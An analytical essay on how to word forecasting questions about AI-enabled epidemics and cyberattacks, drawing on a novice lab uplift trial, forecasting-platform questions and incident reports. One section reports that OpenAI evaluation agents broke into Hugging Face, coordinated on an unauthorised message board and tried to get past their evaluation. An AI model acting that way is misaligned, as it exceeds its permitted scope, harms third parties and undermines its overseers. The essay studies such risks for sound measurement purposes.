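During those 245 years one would expect three or four epidemics, which would provide 5.9 nats of evidence for the higher figure. The years without an epidemic would subtract 2.9 nats. Luck matters a great deal, since two epidemics in quick succession would be enough to give odds of nearly 25 to 1 in favor of the higher figure. If the lower figure is right, the same calculation gives a longer wait of about 410 years. Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same, which is hardly plausible when AI changes so much from year to year.

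The survey covered only 2028. If that year passes without an epidemic, an observer who started out thinking the 1.5% and 0.3% figures equally likely to be correct will end up 49.7% confident in the higher one. The Brier scores will be 0.000225 for the forecaster who said 1.5% and 0.000009 for the one who said 0.3%. Even if 1.5% is correct, the lower forecast will get the better score 98.5% of the time.

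Asking about smaller outbreaks would not help much, because they may also be rare. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts expected fewer than one laboratory escape killing at least 1,000 people by 2050. An ordinary laboratory accident would also be poor evidence about AI.

Even a large epidemic might not settle the question, because the resolver would have to decide whether humans had caused it. Years after Covid-19 appeared, scientists and governments still disagreed about whether it came from a laboratory. If such uncertainty led the resolver to wrongly answer YES in an extra 0.5% of years, the chance of a YES would be 2.0% under the higher figure and 0.8% under the lower. A YES would then multiply the odds by 2.5 instead of five, and the expected wait for odds of 20 to 1 would rise from 245 years to about 470.

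The question could also resolve YES without any AI involvement. An epidemic that began with a careless researcher who never used a chatbot would count in favour of the forecaster who was worried about AI. Requiring AI involvement would bring the question closer to that worry, but it would make a YES even rarer and much harder to establish.

### The case for asking about deaths

There is still a good reason to ask about the epidemic. A VCT score matters to people outside virology mainly because it might be evidence about the chance of mass death. Someone has to connect the score to that chance before a government or company can decide which safeguards are worth their cost. If nobody asks for a number, people will make the connection anyway, but others won't be able to see their assumptions.

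An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual risk of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes a more detailed estimate for epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately. Its model starts with the number of people at different levels of education and estimates how many could synthesise a virus without being stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

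Righetti estimated that if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise viruses as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers make workable plans, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But the 90% intervals for the risk overlap considerably, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median risks of 0.1% and 0.6%. This is only limited support for the survey's results, because Righetti co-wrote the survey and also drew on forecasting data.

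Breaking the risk into steps lets researchers check some assumptions long before an epidemic. For instance, a trial can measure how many people manage to make a virus with AI, although it can't measure how many would want to. Estimates for each step would also reveal when forecasters reach the same overall figure for different reasons and would therefore favour different precautions.

The lack of a track record remains a serious weakness. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people still disagree about how worried to be because there has been no AI-enabled attack to study. The survey's poor forecasts about the VCT are a reason to distrust its other answers, but they don't show whether its estimate of the epidemic risk is too high or too low. An expert who underestimates AI may also overestimate how easily someone could turn AI advice into a weapon.

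Comparisons between the answers may be more reliable than the answers themselves. In the scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, the median expert's estimate of the risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguards are in place. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models' weights private and stop users from bypassing the models' refusals, and companies that make DNA would have to screen customers and orders. If both estimates were three times too high, the safeguards would still cut the risk by about two-thirds.

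By late 2026 the AI companies had only partly met these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts in SecureBio's test, while the best models refused more than 90%. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects about 89% of harmful requests of all kinds, but anyone can download the model and try to remove that behaviour. The 0.4% estimate assumes much stronger protection than this.

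## Forecasts of a laboratory trial with novices

The survey's respondents had to guess what a good score on a written test would mean for somebody trying to make a virus. An uplift trial removes part of that guesswork by measuring what people manage to do with an AI system's help. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which the Forecasting Research Institute had asked people to predict.

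### Eight weeks without a teacher

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main laboratory methods. All of them received four hours of training in using AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to an arm with AI and the internet, and 76 to an arm with the internet only. The AI arm could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

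Between 26 June and 22 August, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve, but they had to find the methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Nobody in either arm could ask another person for help. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

Three core tasks served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The primary endpoint, the main outcome that researchers register in advance, was completing all three. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) did so.

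The trial's outcome is convenient to forecast because laboratory staff judge it against written criteria, and no real attack has to occur. The drawback is the delay before publication. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so a question with a deadline at the end of 2025 would have closed before an answer was published.

### Forecasts of 27% and 12%

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Parry and colleagues give these medians for the share of each arm that would complete all three core tasks:

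| Group | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The overall median forecast implied 21 successes in the AI arm, and the virologists' median implied 31. The superforecasters were closest, at about 12, but they also expected AI to double the success rate.

Which group did best depends partly on how the question is worded. If it had asked for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, the virologists would have come closest. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole panel, and the observed ratio was 0.79. However, these ratios are calculated from group medians rather than from each forecaster's own ratio, and with only 17 virologists, the differences between groups are noisy.

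The same people estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast was 0.3% before they learned the trial's results and 0.2% in a follow-up three months after the first survey. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by the follow-up, so the trial may not explain the whole change. A small change makes sense because the outbreak could also come from trained scientists, from better models than those of 2025, or from a laboratory accident, which the question counted as human-caused.

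The starting figure is harder to explain. It was no higher than in the earlier survey, even though AI had since matched the virologists on their test and the later question used a broader definition that also counted an outbreak causing $1 trillion in damage. Both changes should have raised the figure. But the panels were different, and forecasts in the later one varied widely, with a quarter of the panel giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more, so a few more optimists could have lowered the median a lot.

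Forecasters may also find a milestone more alarming when they imagine it than after AI has passed it. The later panel's answers about hypothetical results are consistent with this. Its median probability for the outbreak was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half the participants completed the core tasks. Even the higher figure is slightly below the 1.5% that the earlier panel gave for the outbreak if there was a good score on a written test.

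### Eight questions about the same people

The answer to "Did AI help the novices?" depends on how the question is worded. Here are eight versions, each with its answer from the published results. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference in AI's favour at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference. By convention, a result is significant if P is below 0.05.

| Question | Result | Answer |
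|---|---|---|
| Did significantly more people with AI complete all three core tasks? | 5.2% against 6.6%, P = 0.759 | NO |
| Did significantly more people with AI succeed at cell culture, counting everybody? | 68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059 | NO |
| Did they, counting only people who attended nearly every session? | 79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025 | YES |
| Did people with AI succeed at cell culture significantly sooner? | about six days sooner, P = 0.02 | YES |
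| Is the pooled estimate of AI's effect on a typical task above 1? | 1.42 | YES |
| Is the whole 95% interval for that estimate above 1? | 0.74 to 2.62 | NO |
| Did more people with AI get through most of the intermediate steps? | 21 of 22 steps | YES |
| Did the AI arm do better at the registered milestone in all four main tasks? | three of four | NO |

The two cell-culture questions differ only in whom they count. Leaving out the 25 people with poor attendance widened the gap from 14 to 17 percentage points. The question that counts everyone is better to forecast because random assignment made the full arms comparable. The people who stay to the end may differ between the arms for reasons unrelated to how useful AI is.

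The choice of statistical test can also change the answer. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also checks whether AI made performance worse, would double the p-value among regular attenders from 0.025 to 0.0504 and change the YES to a NO. The researchers had originally registered a z-test but replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when few people succeed. A z-test on the full sample without the usual correction for small numbers gives a p-value of about 0.042 for cell culture, which changes the NO to a YES. The researchers also lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They made both changes before they knew which participants were in which arm, so there is no sign that they were steering the result, but a question written from the first registration would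 not have matched the published analysis.

They also did not adjust for testing several tasks. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, at least one of four would still show a significant result 19% of the time. A question asking whether AI significantly helped with "any task" would therefore have a fair chance of resolving YES by luck.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers added a statistical model that combines all five tasks. Its pooled estimate is an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task. This is a useful summary, but it can resolve a yes/no question only if the question states how high the probability must be.

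The count of 21 out of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks. Somebody who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so the steps are far from 22 separate experiments. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the announcement of the results, reports 16 of 17 steps instead. For the virus production milestone that the researchers had registered in advance, ten people succeeded in each arm. The AI arm had one more member, so its success rate was 13.0% against 13.2%, which is enough to resolve the last question in the table as NO.

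### Too few successes

The NO resolution on the primary endpoint is weak evidence that AI was useless. The researchers chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Only five people in the internet arm succeeded, so 13 in the AI arm would have had to succeed to bring P below 0.05, a success rate more than two and a half times that of the internet arm. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the internet arm's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

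Hong and colleagues calculate that, because success was so rare, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. A forecaster who thinks such a doubling and no effect are equally likely should still give the doubling a 40% probability after a NO, because the probability of a NO is 64% if the odds double and about 95% if there is no effect. If she also learns the actual counts of four and five successes, which a yes/no result doesn't include, she should lower her estimate to about 30%.

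The endpoint required success in all three core tasks, and hardly anyone could reach it, mainly because so few participants could assemble DNA. The planners had assumed success rates for that task of 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the trial's result, and that differences are easier to detect on tasks where about half of each group succeeds. Success rates in cell culture were close to that level, but growing cells falls far short of making a virus. Anyone writing a question about such a trial has to choose between an endpoint close to the danger and one that the trial can measure well.

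### The same kind of help on a computer

In the same period, the data company Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 novices biology problems to solve entirely on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

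The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. A question asking whether AI at least quadrupled novices' accuracy could therefore resolve YES based on the paper's summary but NO based on its percentages. In Active Site's trial, AI raised the success rate for cell culture by a factor of 1.25, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.8, so comparing 4.16 with 1.25 would exaggerate the difference between the two studies.

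On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts averaged 22.2%. Novices with AI also outscored experts on two of the three other task sets that had expert scores.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and novices with access to them scored 25.3%. o3 scores 43.8% on the virology test, so novices with access to it gained a little under 60% of what they could have gained by copying its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of hard questions, novices with access to models scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%, although some participants had found the test's questions online.

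AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because both groups had received the key scientific paper and didn't have to search for it. The written tests also had only ten participants, who alternated between working with and without AI. The 4.16 figure is therefore less reliable for novices in general than one would expect from the number of questions answered.

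### Between the answer and the bench

Comparing these results shows where a model's help can fail to benefit a novice. A benchmark score measures a model's answer to a question that an expert has phrased well. In a computer-based uplift study, a novice has to ask the right question and recognise a good answer. In the laboratory, the novice must also choose materials, carry out the work by hand over weeks and notice when it has gone wrong.

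The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But part of the contrast comes from how the studies measured success. Scale AI and SecureBio averaged accuracy across separate problems, whereas Active Site's main measure required three successes by the same person. For single laboratory tasks, the ratio between the arms ranged from 0.85 to 1.58, still well below the gain on the computer-based problems.

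The obvious explanation is that novices lacked practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply, and some evidence supports this. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI arm also became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

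But the pattern across tasks fits this explanation badly. Growing cells depends heavily on touch and eyesight, yet more than half of the internet arm taught themselves to do it. The task on which AI gave no benefit was assembling DNA, which begins with a puzzle that can be solved at a desk.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI arm as choosing the right materials for this task, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The original coding implied that only 21% of people who began with a sound plan succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, so part of what looked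 like poor lab technique was the result of bad information.

This also affects the count of 21 steps out of 22, because choosing materials was one of the steps. Whether the AI arm still leads on that count depends on how many people in the internet arm made the same mistake.

An experiment with a laboratory robot supports the same conclusion. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for the robot to assemble DNA, and all three real runs worked, a higher success rate than in the simulated test. The researchers think this was because, in the real runs, they kept showing the model its error messages until the instructions ran. Three runs of one procedure prove little about biology in general, but they show that a written or simulated test can understate a model's practical value.

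The more common worry is that tests overstate how much a model would help novices in the laboratory. Experts write the questions in technical language that a novice would not know how to use, and a novice may not notice when the model's answer is wrong. Some test makers acknowledge this limitation. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning DNA assembly, comes with a statement that it does not directly measure whether models improve laboratory results. Scale AI likewise notes that people would still have to act on what they learned in its study.

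The laboratory trial could also understate or overstate the danger. It may understate it because the participants were beginners at using AI as well as at biology. In the AI arm, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of a failing experiment. A determined attacker would have more than eight weeks and could ask other people for help. People with some university training in biology might also gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is evidence against the idea that more practice with it would have changed the result. This doesn't rule the idea out, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

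The trial may also overstate what a novice could do alone. Active Site provided the laboratory and supplies, simplified some of the tasks, and let participants do them separately instead of linking them into one project. Most of these advantages applied to both arms, so they affect the success rates more than the difference between the arms.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not count on inexperience to protect them. Active Site's results partly support this argument. Novices learned one of the basic skills fairly easily, but about 94% failed to combine three such skills within eight weeks.

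### Models that change faster than trials

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they respond better to badly written requests.

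Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, explains in an article for METR (2026) why such trials are rare. This one cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is between the costs he gives for two of the biology benchmarks such a trial is meant to check, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Staffing is harder, because a team of four spent more than a year on the trial. Righetti would like a trial about every six months, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. He adds that this works only if a developer can still strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

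In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work. The forecasters had already predicted the results of a repeat. After they learned the 2025 results, their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

The forecast for 2026 looks too low. Sixty people in the AI arm requested materials for the DNA task. If better models had led all 60 to a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If completions of all three core tasks had risen in the same proportion, the rate would have been about 11%, which the forecasters did not expect until 2030. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 were probably more capable than the rest. The forecasters also had less reason to think that a correctable error had lowered the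 trial's result, because they saw it before the reanalysis came out.

The forecasters also agreed with one another more closely than a trial of this size could justify. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. With 77 people in the AI arm, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range, and the chance of that would be 18% if the true rate were exactly 7%. The range measures how much the forecasters' best guesses differed, and each forecaster should have allowed for a much wider spread of results.

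If the trial were repeated with the same endpoint and number of people, a question about statistical significance would probably resolve NO again, even if the forecast for 2030 is right. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11% and 6.6% would require about 500 people in each arm. A better question would ask for the success rate in each arm and the average number of steps completed under a published coding rule. It would specify the earliest models that count, allow at least six months after the last session for publication, and be annulled if nobody runs the trial.

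## Questions that resolve on cyberattacks

Event-anchored questions also cover whether anybody would attempt an attack in real life and get away with it, which an uplift trial can't show. They suit hacking better than epidemics because serious break-ins happen every week, so even a six-month question has a chance of resolving YES. The difficulty is deciding which break-ins count.

### Three conditions and a 4% forecast

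The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) has one of the most detailed wordings. The initiative asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The 67 forecasters gave a final combined forecast of 4%, and the question resolved NO.

The question could resolve YES only if a single attack met three conditions. AI had to play a substantial part in the attack, and writing the phishing emails counted as substantial. A government, a major security firm or a technology company's security division had to attribute the attack to a state or a state-linked group. The attack had to cause measurable disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million.

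None of these thresholds is high on its own. In a survey cited in the question's background, half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. But the question excluded many of the most likely incidents, including pure espionage, attacks by criminals without state ties, attacks that defenders blocked, and purely precautionary shutdowns.

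All the conditions had to be met before 1 July, and RAND resolved the question that day. If an attack had happened in June but investigators had traced it to a state only in August, the answer would still have been NO. The forecast therefore depended partly on how fast governments and security firms publish their findings. Separate deadlines for the attack and for the evidence would have avoided this.

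The 4% is also the last forecast before the question closed, when almost no time was left for an attack. It may reflect old forecasts that people never updated, or doubts about how RAND would interpret the news. It is weak evidence of how likely forecasters thought an attack was in December, when the question opened.

### From $1 million to $100 billion

An earlier question, Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), concerned attacks before 2025 that used large language models "in some important way". The full criteria are on a copy of the question, Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. Such an attack counted if it caused a death, did $10 million of damage, or left a company worth at least $100 million, a medical facility or a government facility unable to continue basic functions "at any given point". Read literally,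 the last condition would include a small clinic that went offline for ten minutes.

The final forecast was 0.4%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* shows 35% for the same claim with a deadline of 30 September 2024. Nobody could consistently hold both forecasts at the same time, because any attack before the end of September also comes before the end of the year. But the forecasts came from different groups, and the 0.4% probably dates from the last days of the year.

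Two other Metaculus questions with the same deadline depended on whether an event was "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* (2023) and *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) both resolved NO. With this wording, the resolver has to judge what most people believe about an attack as well as what happened.

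Some newer questions cover damage caused by AI systems without a human attacker. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires an AI system to behave in ways its developers did not intend and directly cause over $100 million in damage. An AI wrote the question's description, including these criteria. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers companies harmed by an agent that their own staff activated.

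| Question | Threshold | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked attack on G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | two-hour outage or over $1 million, among others | 4% | NO |
| Major attack using language models before 2025 | a death, $10 million, or an organisation unable to function | 0.4% | NO |
| AI-run theft of intellectual property before 2025 | over $10 million | 1% | NO |
| AI-caused infrastructure disaster before 2025 | over $1 billion | 0.5% | NO |
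| Loss of control in 2026 | over $100 million | 25% (May 2026) | open |
| Company damaged by its own agent in 2026 | serious damage to a company worth over $10 billion | 21% (April 2026) | open |

Thresholds that mix deaths and money need a rule for combining them. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident with 40 deaths, no serious injuries and $700 million in damage would count as $1.1 billion in losses on Manifold and pass its threshold, but it would meet neither of California's.

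A forecast can also depend mostly on the easier of two ways to resolve YES. In October 2025, Metaculus showed an 80% chance that before 2032 an AI malfunction would lead to at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The forecast for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion was 40%. At $10 million per death, the value Manifold uses, 1,000 deaths equal only $10 billion, a twentieth of the damage threshold. Readers may therefore learn very little from the 40% about the chance of a $200 billion loss.

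*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines an attack costing $100 billion. Damage on that scale would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A question on whether such an attack will happen would almost certainly resolve NO for years. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck in the two routes it analysed, so no one test score would give much warning of a YES.

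Even modest losses are hard to establish. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 estimates and notes that security vendors may have commercial reasons to inflate theirs. Anterola and colleagues use a global figure of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In 2024 the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses, or about $19,000 per complaint. The two figures cover different areas and include different things, but a resolver who relied on reported losses would clearly miss a lot of damage. Question writers who set a dollar threshold should therefore specify who makes the estimate and whether it includes the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

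### Five wordings and three incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted multiple days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and were trying to get past the evaluation. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached some customer data and internal credentials, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in software it had shipped.

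The second test case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's summary, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out about 80–90% of the operation, from reconnaissance to data theft, with little human intervention.

The third is an attack on the European Commission, which detected the first signs on 22 October 2026. A spokesperson later called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

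| Wording | Hugging Face | Espionage campaign | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI carries out a cyberattack" | YES | YES, unless an attack must disrupt something | YES |
| "Malicious use of AI" | NO | YES | YES |
| "Autonomous AI attack" | YES | depends on whether 80–90% is enough | unclear |
| "Damage above $10 million" | NO without a published estimate | NO without a published estimate | NO without a published estimate |
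| "Confirmed by a government" | NO on OpenAI's and METR's reports alone | NO on Anthropic's report alone | YES, if the Commission counts as a government |

Question writers disagree about whether spying is an attack. RAND's criteria exclude espionage that does not disrupt operations. A Polymarket question about a US attack on Iran, copied on the data site Struct, includes unauthorised access to core national systems in its definition of a "major cyberattack". Anthropic's case does not meet RAND's criteria, whoever the victims were, but it could meet Polymarket's definition if they were important enough.

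"Malicious use" would exclude the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had asked the agents to harm the company. The incident fits Manifold's definition of loss of control much better, though the $100 million in damage would still have to be established. Harm to Hugging Face would not count under the question about companies damaged by their own agents, because another company had activated these agents. A question limited to publicly released models would also miss most of the incident. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that was not intended for release.

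Defining "autonomous" by a percentage is useful only if the question specifies what the percentage is of. AI could perform 90% of the steps in an attack while people still make the most important decisions, such as choosing the targets and what to steal. The Hugging Face agents are easier to classify as autonomous, although people started the evaluation and gave the agents their tools.

Under the damage wording, all three cases resolve NO because there is no figure for the damage, which doesn't mean the damage was small. Several organisations investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and a question that counted the cost of those investigations would be closer to YES than one limited to stolen or destroyed property.

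Even government confirmation, which seems the simplest test, can be ambiguous, because officials can describe an incident without confirming it. If a government sues a developer over an attack by the developer's agents, a lenient resolver could accept the lawsuit as confirmation, while a strict one would wait for a court to rule. State of AI used a different threshold in its prediction, which requires an emergency debate at the United Nations or NATO over a specific AI attack. It reported that Anthropic's disclosure prompted letters from Congress and briefings by agencies, but judged that the campaign did not meet that threshold.

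The European case shows how much a question's detailed conditions can affect its resolution. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) says this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack using an AI tool. Even if RAND's question had still been open, it would probably have resolved NO, because the Commission named no attacker and Brussels is not in any of the 19 countries on RAND's list. The Commission had also taken several services offline itself, so the resolver would have had to find out how much of the disruption came from that precaution.

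Proving that AI was involved is a problem for all these wordings. A victim can see what the attacker did to its systems but usually can't tell whether AI chose the steps. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the attackers used its own model, but no developer has records of what an open model does on an attacker's own computer. RAND avoided the problem by accepting credible reports that used terms such as "AI-powered", which makes the answer depend on journalists' and security firms' choice of words. Manifold's billion-dollar question is stricter. It requires that the incident would not have happened without AI, which can rarely be proved when a human team could have done the same work more slowly. Manifold's question about companies and their own agents requires a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, so the resolver at least knows how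 sure to be. Someone also has to decide how much AI involvement is enough. On the 2024 question, one Manifold user asked whether mass phishing with AI-written emails would count, and the published criteria don't cover this.

### What must happen after a model is capable

Anterola and colleagues express the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. A test of hacking skill is mainly evidence about P. Access and motive affect N, while defences affect both P and h.

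Criminals can do as much harm with a weak model as with a strong one. Suppose they use a cheap, weak model for 20,000 attempts a year, of which one in 1,000 succeeds and costs the victim $500,000. That gives 20 successes and $10 million in expected harm. If they instead use a much better model for only two attempts, each with a 50% chance of causing $10 million in damage, the expected harm is the same. But a question about whether any single attack will cause at least $10 million in damage resolves NO in the first case and has a 75% chance of resolving YES in the second, if the attempts are independent.

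Safeguards can reduce attackers' access to a model and the help they get from it. In a test of attempts to get round its models' safeguards, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through, though OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them. The Hugging Face break-in shows that keeping a model from the public does not entirely remove the risk.

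Motive matters most for the gravest attacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts to estimate the probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. The group was small and the estimates very uncertain, but even the higher estimate was far from certainty. Someone would still have to want to release such a worm, and it would have to spread faster than defenders could stop it.

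Defenders can also use the same models first. If a company finds a flaw in May and its customers install the fix in June, an attacker who discovers the flaw in July can't use it against them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A question about such a rise would have resolved NO on that evidence, even though models had become much better at hacking.

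RAND was right to exclude prevented attacks from a question about disruption, since otherwise any blocked phishing email might count. But the question can then resolve NO because nobody tried, because every attempt failed, or because defenders stopped a serious attack at the last moment. A second question could be whether a national cyber agency will report stopping an AI-run intrusion into critical infrastructure. It would provide evidence about attempts, but only if the agency was willing to disclose them.

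Agencies and victims often have reasons not to disclose attacks. The European Commission confirmed an attack against it four weeks after detecting it, and only after Politico had reported it. The Commission's spokesperson said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. A question about such an attack with a deadline of 31 October and no extra time for evidence would have resolved NO, even though the Commission was already dealing with one.

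### Skilled models and ordinary attacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

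The finding closely matches the NCSC's earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027. The NCSC considered it highly likely that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more damaging by improving existing methods, and did not expect it to create new ones. A question about a rise in AI-assisted attacks would therefore have resolved YES, while one about "a novel type of AI cyberattack" would still be at NO.

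Test scores don't measure actual cyberattacks. In May, when the best models were solving AISI's undefended simulated networks, AISI noted that the models started with initial access. It said the results did not show how well their skills would carry over to defended systems in the real world.

Part of that gap has since closed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a better-protected simulated network with no planted route for the attacker. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automated protection on its computers but no team responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had disabled the models'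 safeguards.

AISI tests the best models, without their safeguards, on networks designed to be difficult, whereas the NCSC's finding suggests that most attackers use cheaper models on organisations that neglected basic security. A higher top score therefore need not lead to more attacks the next month, but a better free model might, even if it scores far below the best models.

The NCSC news release *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. As a forecasting question, this would be far too easy to resolve YES, because even a failed phishing attempt against a water company is arguably an attack. Adding RAND's two-hour outage rule would make the question much more informative. Leaving out the requirement to name a state would usually let the resolver decide sooner.

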